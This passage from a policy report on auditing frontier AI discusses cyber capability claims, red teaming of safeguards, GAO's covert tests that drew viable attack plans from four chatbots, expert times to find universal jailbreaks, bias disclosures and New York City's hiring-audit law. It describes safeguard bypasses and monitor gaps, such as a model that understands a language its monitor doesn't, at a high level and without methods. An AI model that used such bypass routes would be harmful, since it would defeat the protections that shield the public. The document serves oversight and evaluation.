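Irregular's and OpenAI's findings appear to contradict each other, but both could be right because the test conditions differed. Irregular tested without public internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access. In one browser test, Irregular had also switched off a protective layer, whereas OpenAI reports that Astra's attack got through every layer of the public version. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened", which OpenAI's published threshold doesn't define. A regulator would have to define the term before it could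 settle the disagreement.

The word "many" is a bigger problem. OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system, but refers to "several" such evaluations on targets "including" these two. A regulator should therefore ask for the complete list of evaluations, including every failure and the time spent on each. Two successes in two attempts would support the classification much better than two in twenty. Two in twenty would still be alarming, but people could dispute whether it amounted to "many" systems.

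The regulator could check the successes fairly directly. OpenAI has reported the flaws to the organisations that maintain the software, which are independent of OpenAI and can say whether the flaws were real, serious and previously unknown. No comparable independent group exists to check a biological plan. The regulator could also have a security team run the browser attack against the public version, and read the logs to see whether the experts had kept to their rule. When the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack, they told it which version to target. The rule probably doesn't forbid this kind of help, but an auditor should read the exact words.

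None of this would show that Astra can do it again. To test that, independent testers would need to give Astra the same tools and budget and try it on new targets that OpenAI had not chosen. If it failed on nearly all of them, the regulator would have good grounds to dispute the first condition. OpenAI could still rely on the second condition. Zero Energy later provided some support for it, but only in a simulation and with a head start that AISI hadn't planned.

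Companies might have a motive to overstate a model's abilities, since a model that seems dangerous also seems impressive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how sceptics accused Anthropic of this over Mythos Preview, and pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. But an overestimate mainly leads to unnecessary restrictions, so a regulator with limited time should concentrate on the most capable models that a company places below Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol's placement below Critical looks sound so far, because the model failed Zero Energy every time and solved only 15% of the FrontierCyber challenges.

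### The same skills in defence

Astra's ability to find flaws is also useful to the people who fix them. After the browser and operating-system tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports and repairs for the flaws it had found. AISI's engineers have used frontier models to look for configuration errors in their research platform. A high score on a cyber test is therefore evidence of skill, but it does not show that anyone has misused the model or that releasing it would do more harm than good.

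Some cyber skills help attackers more than defenders. Defenders need to find flaws and sometimes need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, but most of them seldom need to hide from a security team. A regulator would therefore learn more from separate scores for finding flaws, exploiting them and avoiding detection than from one overall score.

The tests also don't measure uplift, which is how much a model would help a human attacker. AISI did not measure it for the models in Zero Energy, and OpenAI's experts deliberately kept their own knowledge out of the work. Criminals would combine the model's abilities with their own. A trial could measure uplift by giving some hackers a model and others only their usual tools, then comparing how far each group got through a simulated network. This would be the cyber counterpart of the laboratory trial with 153 novices, and the results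 would be much easier to score.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on who gets the ability first. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue access programme. Such limits give defenders a head start, though it may be short. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on its cyber tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders would have to find the flaws, repair them and get the repairs installed in that time. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

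## Red teaming of safeguards

The safety of models as capable as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra depends on their safeguards. Red teams test these safeguards by attacking the product as a malicious customer would.

### Layers of protection

Developers combine refusal training, filters, account monitoring and limits on access. The filters check what the user sends and what the model writes, and can stop an answer before the user sees it. Account monitoring lets developers ban customers who appear to be planning harm.

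A filter may have several stages. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model that checks whether the answer would break OpenAI's policy. In two versions of GPT-5.6, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and pause the answer if it seems to be turning harmful. OpenAI reasons that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so it puts barriers along the whole chain. Anthropic has said that it "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated", as quoted in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

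It is hard to work out the strength of a whole system of safeguards from the strength of its layers. If three layers each stopped 90% of harmful requests and failed independently, only one request in 1,000 would get through. But attackers look for an approach that gets past all three at once, and if they find one, this calculation no longer applies.

The layers also act at different times. Refusals and filters work before the user gets an answer, while account monitoring may catch the user only after they have read it. A ban at that point only prevents further requests.

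Open-weight models lose most of these layers, because anyone who downloads the model can switch off the filters, and no company monitors the account. Users can also remove the trained refusals cheaply. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that further training by a user might undo the protection.

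### What a red-team exercise should disclose

A red team usually starts with a list of requests that the company's policy forbids and looks for a jailbreak. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of forbidden requests to the same model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds the condition that the answers should be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Without this condition, testers might count a jailbreak as successful when the model agrees to help but writes nonsense. Even an accurate answer may not help a novice who can't follow it.

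The testers then report what they found, the company changes its safeguards, and the testers try again. To make sense of the result, a reader would need the company to disclose:

- who the testers were, how skilled they were at breaking safeguards and in the subject itself, who paid them, and whether they could publish
- how many hours they spent on each type of harm, and how long they took to succeed for the first time
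- which version they attacked and which layers were on, including whether the company exempted them from account bans
- what counted as a failure of the safeguards: one forbidden answer, one accurate answer, or a universal jailbreak
- how many bypasses they found, how serious each was and which requests it covered, without the method
- what the company changed in response, and on what date
- whether the same testers attacked the changed version, for how long, and with what result.

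If a system card gives only the fact that experts spent 300 hours red teaming the model, a regulator can't tell whether ten generalists spent 30 hours each repeating attacks they had read about or two specialists worked for a month on new ones. Nor can the regulator tell whether they found a universal jailbreak in the sixth hour or none at all, whether the company switched off account bans, or whether it tested only one type of harm. The type of harm matters a great deal because a model can be much better protected against some harms than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies describes a model that his team jailbroke in about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Three hundred hours of biology testing would have revealed almost nothing about that model's other protections.

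Computing time is no easier to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on a single GPU. The figure shows that OpenAI spent a lot of money on the problem, but on its own it doesn't show how many jailbreaks the search found or whether a skilled person would have found different ones. OpenAI also promises to "reproduce, mitigate and retest" jailbreaks that people report. An auditor could check this process claim against a dated log of reports, fixes and retests.

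A developer's definition of failure can obscure as much about a red-teaming result as the number of hours spent testing. When Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Opus 5.5, a reader would also want to know how many less severe jailbreaks it found and what it counted as critical.

### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested four consumer AI products without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to examine how people could misuse commercially available AI. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November, covers Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most-used platforms as of April. The investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each of two scenarios. The report identifies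 the platforms only by letter, so readers can't tell which product gave which answers.

One scenario was a mass-casualty attack with an improvised explosive device. The other was a physical attack on the electrical grid, meant to cause economic harm. For the grid attack, one platform suggested a drone and the other suggested firearms. Neither scenario involved biology or hacking.

GAO's requests set off safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals, deleted information and account suspension. The investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques and obtained usable attack information from each platform in less than 12 hours. All four platforms provided specific targets, and the two in the explosives scenario also provided an exact date and time.

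GAO then checked the information through research, site visits and expert interviews. A bomb squad commander confirmed that the device would detonate, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026). For safety, the investigators modified some checks and did not test every instruction. They concluded that the plans were "largely viable" but cautioned that a real attack's success would depend on many other factors.

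The plans also contained mistakes. Some maps were wrong, and one response did not account for walls that would have hidden the targets. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, told Cybernews that the two platforms in the explosives scenario were "free of hallucinations". However, IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one proposed date did not match any scheduled event. Only the explosives plans gave exact dates, so the error must have been in one of them, and Walsh may have meant only the instructions for the device.

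After the tests were over, one company suspended an investigator's account and two others removed parts of the chat histories. GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

The results are weak evidence about safeguards against biological misuse, which several companies have made much stronger than their other protections. But they do show a gap in SB 53, whose clause on expert-level assistance does not cover conventional bombs. A developer in California would therefore probably not have to mention a failure like this one in its summary of catastrophic risks.

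### What GAO conceded and what the companies answered

GAO ran the test once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). MeriTalk (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that this was too few trials for statistical significance, that the results captured one point in time, and that they did not support comparisons among platforms. But one failure is enough to refute a claim that a product's safeguards always hold, and more trials would show how often they fail.

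The products were also older than those on sale when the report came out. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the tests. SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, said it had improved every layer of its technology. It also said that it moderates accounts differently and that GAO's paid American accounts counted as lower risk than free or foreign ones. This is a sensible policy, but a test on one kind of account may not reveal how the product treats another. The policy also gives attackers a reason to get an account that the company trusts.

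Anthropic's main objection was that GAO could not measure uplift because it had no baseline of people doing the same work by ordinary search. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. Yet GAO says on its product page that the information "wasn't new" and that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours "rather than weeks or months". GAO had no control group to support that claim about speed.

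The safeguards failed, because they were supposed to stop the product from giving this help. The objection that a patient attacker could have found the same material in a library is a fair point about harm, but it doesn't show that the safeguards worked.

Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's findings, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). GAO had withheld its prompts and methods from the published report to keep anyone from copying them. In its October letter, quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked for more detail to reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. Companies can't reliably fix a weakness they can't reproduce, so a regulator that runs covert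 tests will need a secure way to give them this detail.

OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. The investigators did use outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. GAO replied that its methodology section gave more information and that ChatGPT had ultimately supplied usable material. An annotated transcript, shown to the company in confidence, could settle this kind of dispute.

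OpenAI also reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three fell short of its policies. A company could therefore truthfully report a 99% success rate for a test in which the investigators got what they wanted. One of the companies told Walsh that GAO's more than 300 prompts had led in roughly equal parts to harmless answers, refusals and redirections towards something safer. The percentage of requests handled safely is a poor measure of a safeguard when an attacker needs only a few harmful answers.

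OpenAI then replayed the requests behind those 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra. The newer model generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives, and it refused the requests that had led to the three bad responses. This is useful evidence that OpenAI dealt with the specific failures, though nobody outside the company had verified the results for the report. It is much weaker evidence of how Astra would have done in GAO's test, because the investigators tried something else when a platform refused them, whereas a replay sends the same requests whatever the new model answers. To find out whether Astra is harder to break, someone would have to try new attacks on it.

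### Testing with the developers' help

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), usually test safeguards in cooperation with the companies. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes what OpenAI and Anthropic gave them in 2025. To help AISI test protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitors. Anthropic gave both governments access to its classifiers and to Claude at several stages of development.

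With this access, the testers found flaws that the companies had missed or misjudged. CAISI, working with OpenAI, found two new vulnerabilities in the company's systems. OpenAI's engineers at first thought these were useless to an attacker, but the researchers used them to take over another user's agent in half of their attempts. The vulnerabilities threatened customers' security and were not a way to get weapons advice, but they show that a company can badly misjudge the seriousness of a flaw it already knows about. At Anthropic, government testers found a universal jailbreak so severe that the company restructured its whole safeguard system instead of patching the flaw. Anthropic concluded that deeper access could help testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities.

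Each kind of access lets testers answer a question that GAO had to leave open or settle in some other way. They can compare a jailbroken model's answers with those of a model without guardrails to judge whether the jailbreak gets the model's full ability or a weaker version. The policy guidance shows them what the company forbids. With the monitors, they can see which layer reacted and when, whereas GAO could not tell why parts of its chats had disappeared.

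But testers who work with a company may examine something other than what customers get. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including those in which the model acts as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version it received was misconfigured. OpenAI may well have fixed the jailbreak, but the public has no independent confirmation that it did.

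GAO's approach avoided that problem because its investigators used the same products as everyone else and the companies had no chance to prepare. A regulator could combine the two methods. Experts with deep access would look for weaknesses before release, and the regulator would buy ordinary accounts a few weeks later to check that the fixes had reached the public.

### Measuring the effort it takes

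By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025), published the same month, warned that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. Under pass/fail grading, every product would fail, and a regulator could not tell which companies had done good work. AISI therefore also records how much expert time a bypass takes.

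| Test | Forbidden requests | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier of two leading systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| AISI, system released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| Davies, a single model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| Davies, the same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| The Decoder, on AISI's test of GPT-5.5 | Cyber misuse | 6 hours |

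GAO's limit of 12 hours doesn't belong in this table, which lists times for experts to find a universal jailbreak. GAO's limit is for the time its investigators took to get a complete plan using known techniques.

The widely quoted figure of a roughly 40-fold improvement comes from the first two rows. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents it as the change "between model generations". AISI itself more carefully describes two leading systems released six months apart, without saying that one replaced the other. The attacks also differed in kind, since the tester broke the earlier system with a publicly known weakness but had to invent a new attack for the later one. The comparison shows that a company can make a product far harder to break, but two systems are not enough to establish a trend for the industry.

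AISI attributes the gains mostly to the money and work that companies put into their defences. More capable models are not automatically safer. In a public competition that AISI analysed, models' scores on a general test of ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language that its monitor doesn't. Simple, widely available attacks still worked on other AI systems released at about the same time as the best-defended ones, and some of these systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

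The six-hour result for GPT-5.5 suggests that at least one company has extended strong protection beyond biology, although Davies' ten-minute result came from a different model and a different mix of requests. Cyber safeguards are harder to build because many forbidden requests resemble a defender's ordinary work. AISI observes that companies can more easily build safeguards for subjects with few innocent uses.

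Hours of effort are useful to a regulator because it can compare them with what different attackers can do. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the one that took its experts seven hours. An amateur who spends weeks probing a product also gives the company many chances to notice and ban him. If the testers were exempt from bans, their hours may therefore understate the difficulty for a real attacker. A well-resourced group, however, could hire an expert for seven hours at very little cost.

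The time needed to bypass a safeguard also depends on the tester and the tools available. A specialist with a collection of earlier attacks may finish in an hour what takes a newcomer a week. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the time an expert needed before then may be a poor guide to the effort an attack takes now. If a test ends without a bypass, the hours spent give only a lower limit on the effort those testers would need.

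A regulator could deal with some of this by having several independent teams attack the same released version, using the same definition of success, and reporting both the fastest and the typical time to succeed. It should ask for separate figures for biology and cyber, and for new figures after any major change to the filters.

A regulator should also ask how quickly the company fixes a jailbreak once someone finds it. The first person to discover one may need seven hours, but anyone he shares it with may need only minutes. If the fix takes two weeks, the product is easy to break for those two weeks, however long the jailbreak took to find. A fast fix limits the damage when the company hosts the model itself. The company can't fix downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so a jailbreak that works on them will keep working.

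## Disclosures of known biases

A product's safeguards can also refuse one person's request but allow the same request from someone else. A report on a model's known biases might reveal this, and proposals for mandatory disclosure often cover both bias and dangerous capabilities. But lawmakers want bias reports mainly because a biased model can treat people unfairly, for instance when it screens job applications. This concern is much older than the one about AI and weapons. Researchers observed algorithmic discrimination in admissions as early as the 1980s, according to *It's complicated* (2025), a paper on the EU AI Act and discrimination.

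### What the rules ask for

"Known biases" can mean several things. A model may treat groups of people differently, which a tester can measure by giving it two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Its training data may be skewed, with far more text in some languages than in others. It may also have a political slant, which testers look for by asking it the same thing about opposing sides.

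Annex XI of the EU AI Act, which already applies, lists the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep. They must describe their training data and, where applicable, their methods for detecting identifiable biases in it. The annex doesn't explicitly require them to report which biases those methods found, so a developer could describe a thorough search and leave out the results.

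Annex IV requires more but covers only "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their developers must document how accurate the system is for the groups it is meant to be used on, and any foreseeable sources of discrimination. Standard Intelligence's *Fairness and bias*, a compliance guide, adds that Article 10 of the act requires these developers to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination. These duties do not apply yet.

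US Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs have proposed the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a House bill that would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write disclosure rules within a year. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), Beyer gave biased decisions on housing and loans as a reason for the bill. The bill doesn't use the word "bias". Its disclosure rules would cover a broad description of the training data, including demographic and language information, and results on standard benchmarks. The bill lists biological weapons, cybersecurity, loans and hiring together among the sensitive subjects for those results.

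The bill would let companies redact material for security reasons or to comply with federal law. Unlike California's SB 53, it has no separate exemption for trade secrets. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* (2026) recorded no action on the bill since 26 March, when the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

Federal agencies already have to ask about bias when they buy language models. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, turned the order into purchasing rules that December. Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to request, at a minimum, the model's acceptable use policy; its model, system or data card; guidance for users;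 and a way to report biased answers. For some uses, an agency may also ask for the results and methods of the company's bias tests, the system prompts, and the types of output that its safety filters restrict.

The rules do not cover national security systems, and agencies should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions in May. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the memorandum bars no particular model and only requires companies to supply information. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting companies evaluate themselves, a weakness shared by most of California's safety disclosures.

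### What bias results can show about misuse

A bias report doesn't measure biological or cyber capability. A model could treat every group identically and still give all of them effective help with a pathogen. An auditor also couldn't use evidence of a political slant to determine whether the model can break into a network.

Bias results are more useful for checking safeguards, particularly if refusals vary with the user's language or apparent identity. AISI has noted that a model may understand a language that its monitor doesn't. An overall average can hide such a gap. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of forbidden requests in English but 80% in another language. If only 5% of the test requests are in the second language, the developer could truthfully report an overall success rate of 98%.

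If a product refuses more harmless biology questions from Hindi speakers than from English speakers, it is unfair to Hindi speakers but no easier to misuse. If it answers more forbidden questions in Hindi, an attacker could exploit the difference. A report that gives only the total refusal rate for each language would not show which problem a product has. Equal rates would not show that the product is safe either, because its filter could miss half of all forbidden requests in every language.

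To test this properly, a developer would have to run the same forbidden requests in each language and, separately, the same harmless ones. It would also need a fairly large set of requests. For example, a product might refuse 58 of 61 forbidden requests in one language and 54 of 61 in another. If the filter worked equally well in both languages and the two sets of results were independent, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about a third of the time. Vought's memorandum says that some purchases will need benchmarks that compare performance across languages, but the benchmarks it mentions measure bias, helpfulness, honesty and accuracy, so an agency could get all of those scores and still not know whether the filters catch weapons requests in every language.

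Companies sometimes treat users differently on purpose, as SpaceXAI said it does with paid American accounts. A bias auditor might object to this as unequal treatment based on nationality, while a misuse auditor would ask whether the distinction predicts who is dangerous. The same data on refusals by account type would help both.

Training-data disclosures could also help auditors check safeguard claims, for example by showing what dangerous material a developer left out of an open-weight model's training data. The demographic and language figures required by the House bill would not show this, but the summary of data sources it also requires might. However, the bill exempts any "fully open-source model" without defining the term. If the FTC read it to include open-weight models, the exemption would cover the products for which this information matters most.

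Vought's memorandum lets agencies request a list of the outputs that a company's filters restrict, which may be the most useful item for a misuse auditor. The list would show whether the filters are meant to cover virology or malicious code, but not how often they work.

### New York City's hiring audits

Bias rules also provide evidence about audits, because New York City has required bias audits since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose whom to promote must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results, and notify applicants that it uses the tool.

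The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them. For tools that select candidates, the formula is

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. By a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the city's rules also largely let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

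In autumn 2023, researchers from Cornell University and the institute Data & Society tested compliance by having 155 students look for the audits as a job seeker would. For their study, *Null Compliance* (2024), the students searched for the documents of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

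The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and 124 of the 391 had no job open in New York at the time. Others may have had an audit that the students couldn't find, or may have sent notices only to people who applied. The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the findings are weaker evidence about shops and restaurants.

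The biggest obstacle was that employers decided for themselves whether the law covered them. The law applies only if a tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions, including a human's. Two companies could use the same software but have different duties because one gave its scores slightly more weight. Outsiders cannot see how much weight a hiring manager gives a score. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

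The published audits may also have been unusually favourable. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, fell below that threshold. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with two areas below 0.8, although the researchers could not establish why. Employers had a motive to withhold bad results because a rejected applicant could use them in a lawsuit that cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

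More audits have appeared since then, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 public reports by early November 2024. But without knowing how many employers the law covers, nobody can say whether most of them have published an audit or only a tiny fraction have.

### The Comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller examined how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025, and in December 2025 called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that in one case the hotline told the caller to complain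 to the employer.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, including problems with audit quality and auditor independence. The department had not used its own procedures for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the department reviewed only employers that had at least tried to comply, and none that had published nothing. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because the department mostly waited for complaints, and most complaints might never have reached it.

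The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about. *Null Compliance* had concluded that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller disagreed, so the department may have had powers it didn't use.

The city's approach may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an early focus on algorithmic decision-making. It also advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

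### What carries over to AI developers

Regulators of frontier AI have some advantages over New York City. The table compares Local Law 144 with the state laws on frontier developers.

| | Local Law 144 | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Employers, most of whom lease the tool | The companies that train the models |
| What decides coverage | How much the employer relies on the tool | Computing used in training, and revenue |
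| Required measure | Impact ratios | None |
| Pass mark | None | None; each large developer sets its own thresholds |
| Outside audit | Every year | Only in Illinois, from 2028 |

Coverage should be a much smaller problem in regulating AI developers. A handful of companies train the largest models, and regulators can name most of them from public information. A company would struggle to deny that it trained a very large model, even though it keeps the computing records itself. It also can't blame a supplier for withholding access, as an employer that leases its software can.

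Null compliance could still occur with individual tests. If a summary doesn't mention human-directed hacking, the developer may not have tested for it, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may have left out a bad result. A reader of the summary can't tell which, just as the Cornell students couldn't tell why an audit was missing. A regulator could solve much of this by giving developers a fixed list of tests and requiring them, for each one, to report the result or write "not run" and give a reason.

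Local Law 144 is stricter than the state AI laws in that it prescribes what to measure, so the Comptroller's staff had a definite list to check the 32 companies against. A reviewer of a Californian summary would have no comparable list.

AI developers probably have an incentive to hide bad results too. A developer that publishes evidence of a dangerous ability may worry about lawsuits, lost customers or new restrictions. It could avoid the problem by never running the test, which *Null Compliance* calls deliberate ignorance. Many employers could withhold a bad audit without attracting attention because there were thousands of them. A few well-known developers would find this harder if someone checked every release.

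There are fewer AI companies to watch, but their biological and cyber tests are far harder to judge than audits built around a simple ratio, and the city department missed most of the apparent problems in those audits. Complaints are also unlikely to reveal what regulators miss. A rejected applicant knows that she applied and may suspect that software played a part, but nobody outside an AI company would normally notice that it had left a worrying biology test out of its summary.

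## What a test that finds nothing can prove

A single forbidden answer proves that a product's safeguards can fail, and a single successful break-in proves that a model can hack. Failed attempts don't prove the opposite, because the next attempt might have worked. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. A developer that calls its model safe is claiming an upper bound, so it has to generalize from a limited number of failed attempts to everything that anyone might try.

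### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose a tester sends a product n forbidden requests and the safeguards block them all. If each request had the same chance p of getting through, independently of the others, the probability of this clean result would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

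If a product passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean tests, the bound is about 1%. A product that lets through 1% of forbidden requests would pass 300 tests without a failure about one time in 20, so the clean result doesn't rule that rate out.

Someone who tries 100 times at a 1% success rate has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of tests.

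| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still compatible (95%) | Chance that 100 attempts at that rate include a success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

These are the highest rates consistent with the results, and the true rate could be far lower or zero. But to be confident that a person with 100 attempts has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding, a tester needs about 58 clean tests for each of those attempts. Account bans can help by reducing the number of attempts.

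The tests also have to be independent. Anthropic ran each of its 61 cyber requests ten times. If a product had blocked all 610 runs, the bound would be about 0.5%, assuming the runs were independent. But if a request gets the same result every time, ten runs provide no more information than one, and the bound is about 5%.

The same calculation applies to capability. A model that fails all ten attempts at a simulated network could still have a true success rate of up to 26%.

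### Attackers who choose and adapt

The 3/n rule applies to requests drawn at random from the same population as the tester's, but attackers don't choose their requests at random. For example, a filter might block every ordinary request but fail on one unusual kind that makes up one in 100,000 of the requests a tester might send. A test with 300 random requests would almost certainly miss that kind, while an attacker who found it could get through every time.

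Attackers also learn from their failures. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps, using an open-weight coding model and 36 hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The model solved more puzzles when its attempts built on earlier failures than when it made the same number of independent attempts. The usual formula for combining repeated attempts doesn't apply when each attempt depends on the last.

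Wei and colleagues spent less than $36 on computing to raise the success rate by more than 40% over a baseline of 58%. The baseline allowed one attempt per puzzle and the best results allowed several, so part of the gain came from trying again. Real attackers can also try again if they have their own copy of the target, but they have far fewer chances against a live system that locks an account after a few failed logins. An auditor should therefore ask which situation the developer's claim covers.

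A skilled red team that adapts its attacks gives better evidence than a fixed list of requests, because it behaves more like an attacker. If the team finds nothing, though, no formula converts that result into an upper bound on the risk.

### How far scores rise with more effort

The arithmetic also assumes that the testers elicited the model's best performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

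A test can miss a capability because its computing budget is too small. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, when each attempt was capped at 2.5 million tokens, the longest cyber tasks that the best models could complete with 80% reliability were ones that would take a person about two hours. With a cap of 50 million, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack, on less than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 20 million would have recorded only failures. Another 300 runs under the same cap would have given a more precise success rate at 20 million tokens, but would not have shown whether the models could finish with more.

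Testing with a larger token budget need not cost much per run. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's study with Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. The total still grows when an evaluator has to repeat many tasks several times.

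Extra computing improves results much more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared typical published computing budgets with larger ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, ten times the budget added 11.7 percentage points on average, although the gain varied widely between models and the test had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a medical test, more than 600 times the budget added only 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a piece of code. If so, a small budget is more likely to hide cyber ability than the ability to answer written biology questions. However, none of these benchmarks tests weapons-related biology, so a biological evaluator would have to check whether a larger budget changes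 the results there.

An auditor can look at whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope at the limit as

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log10(2)

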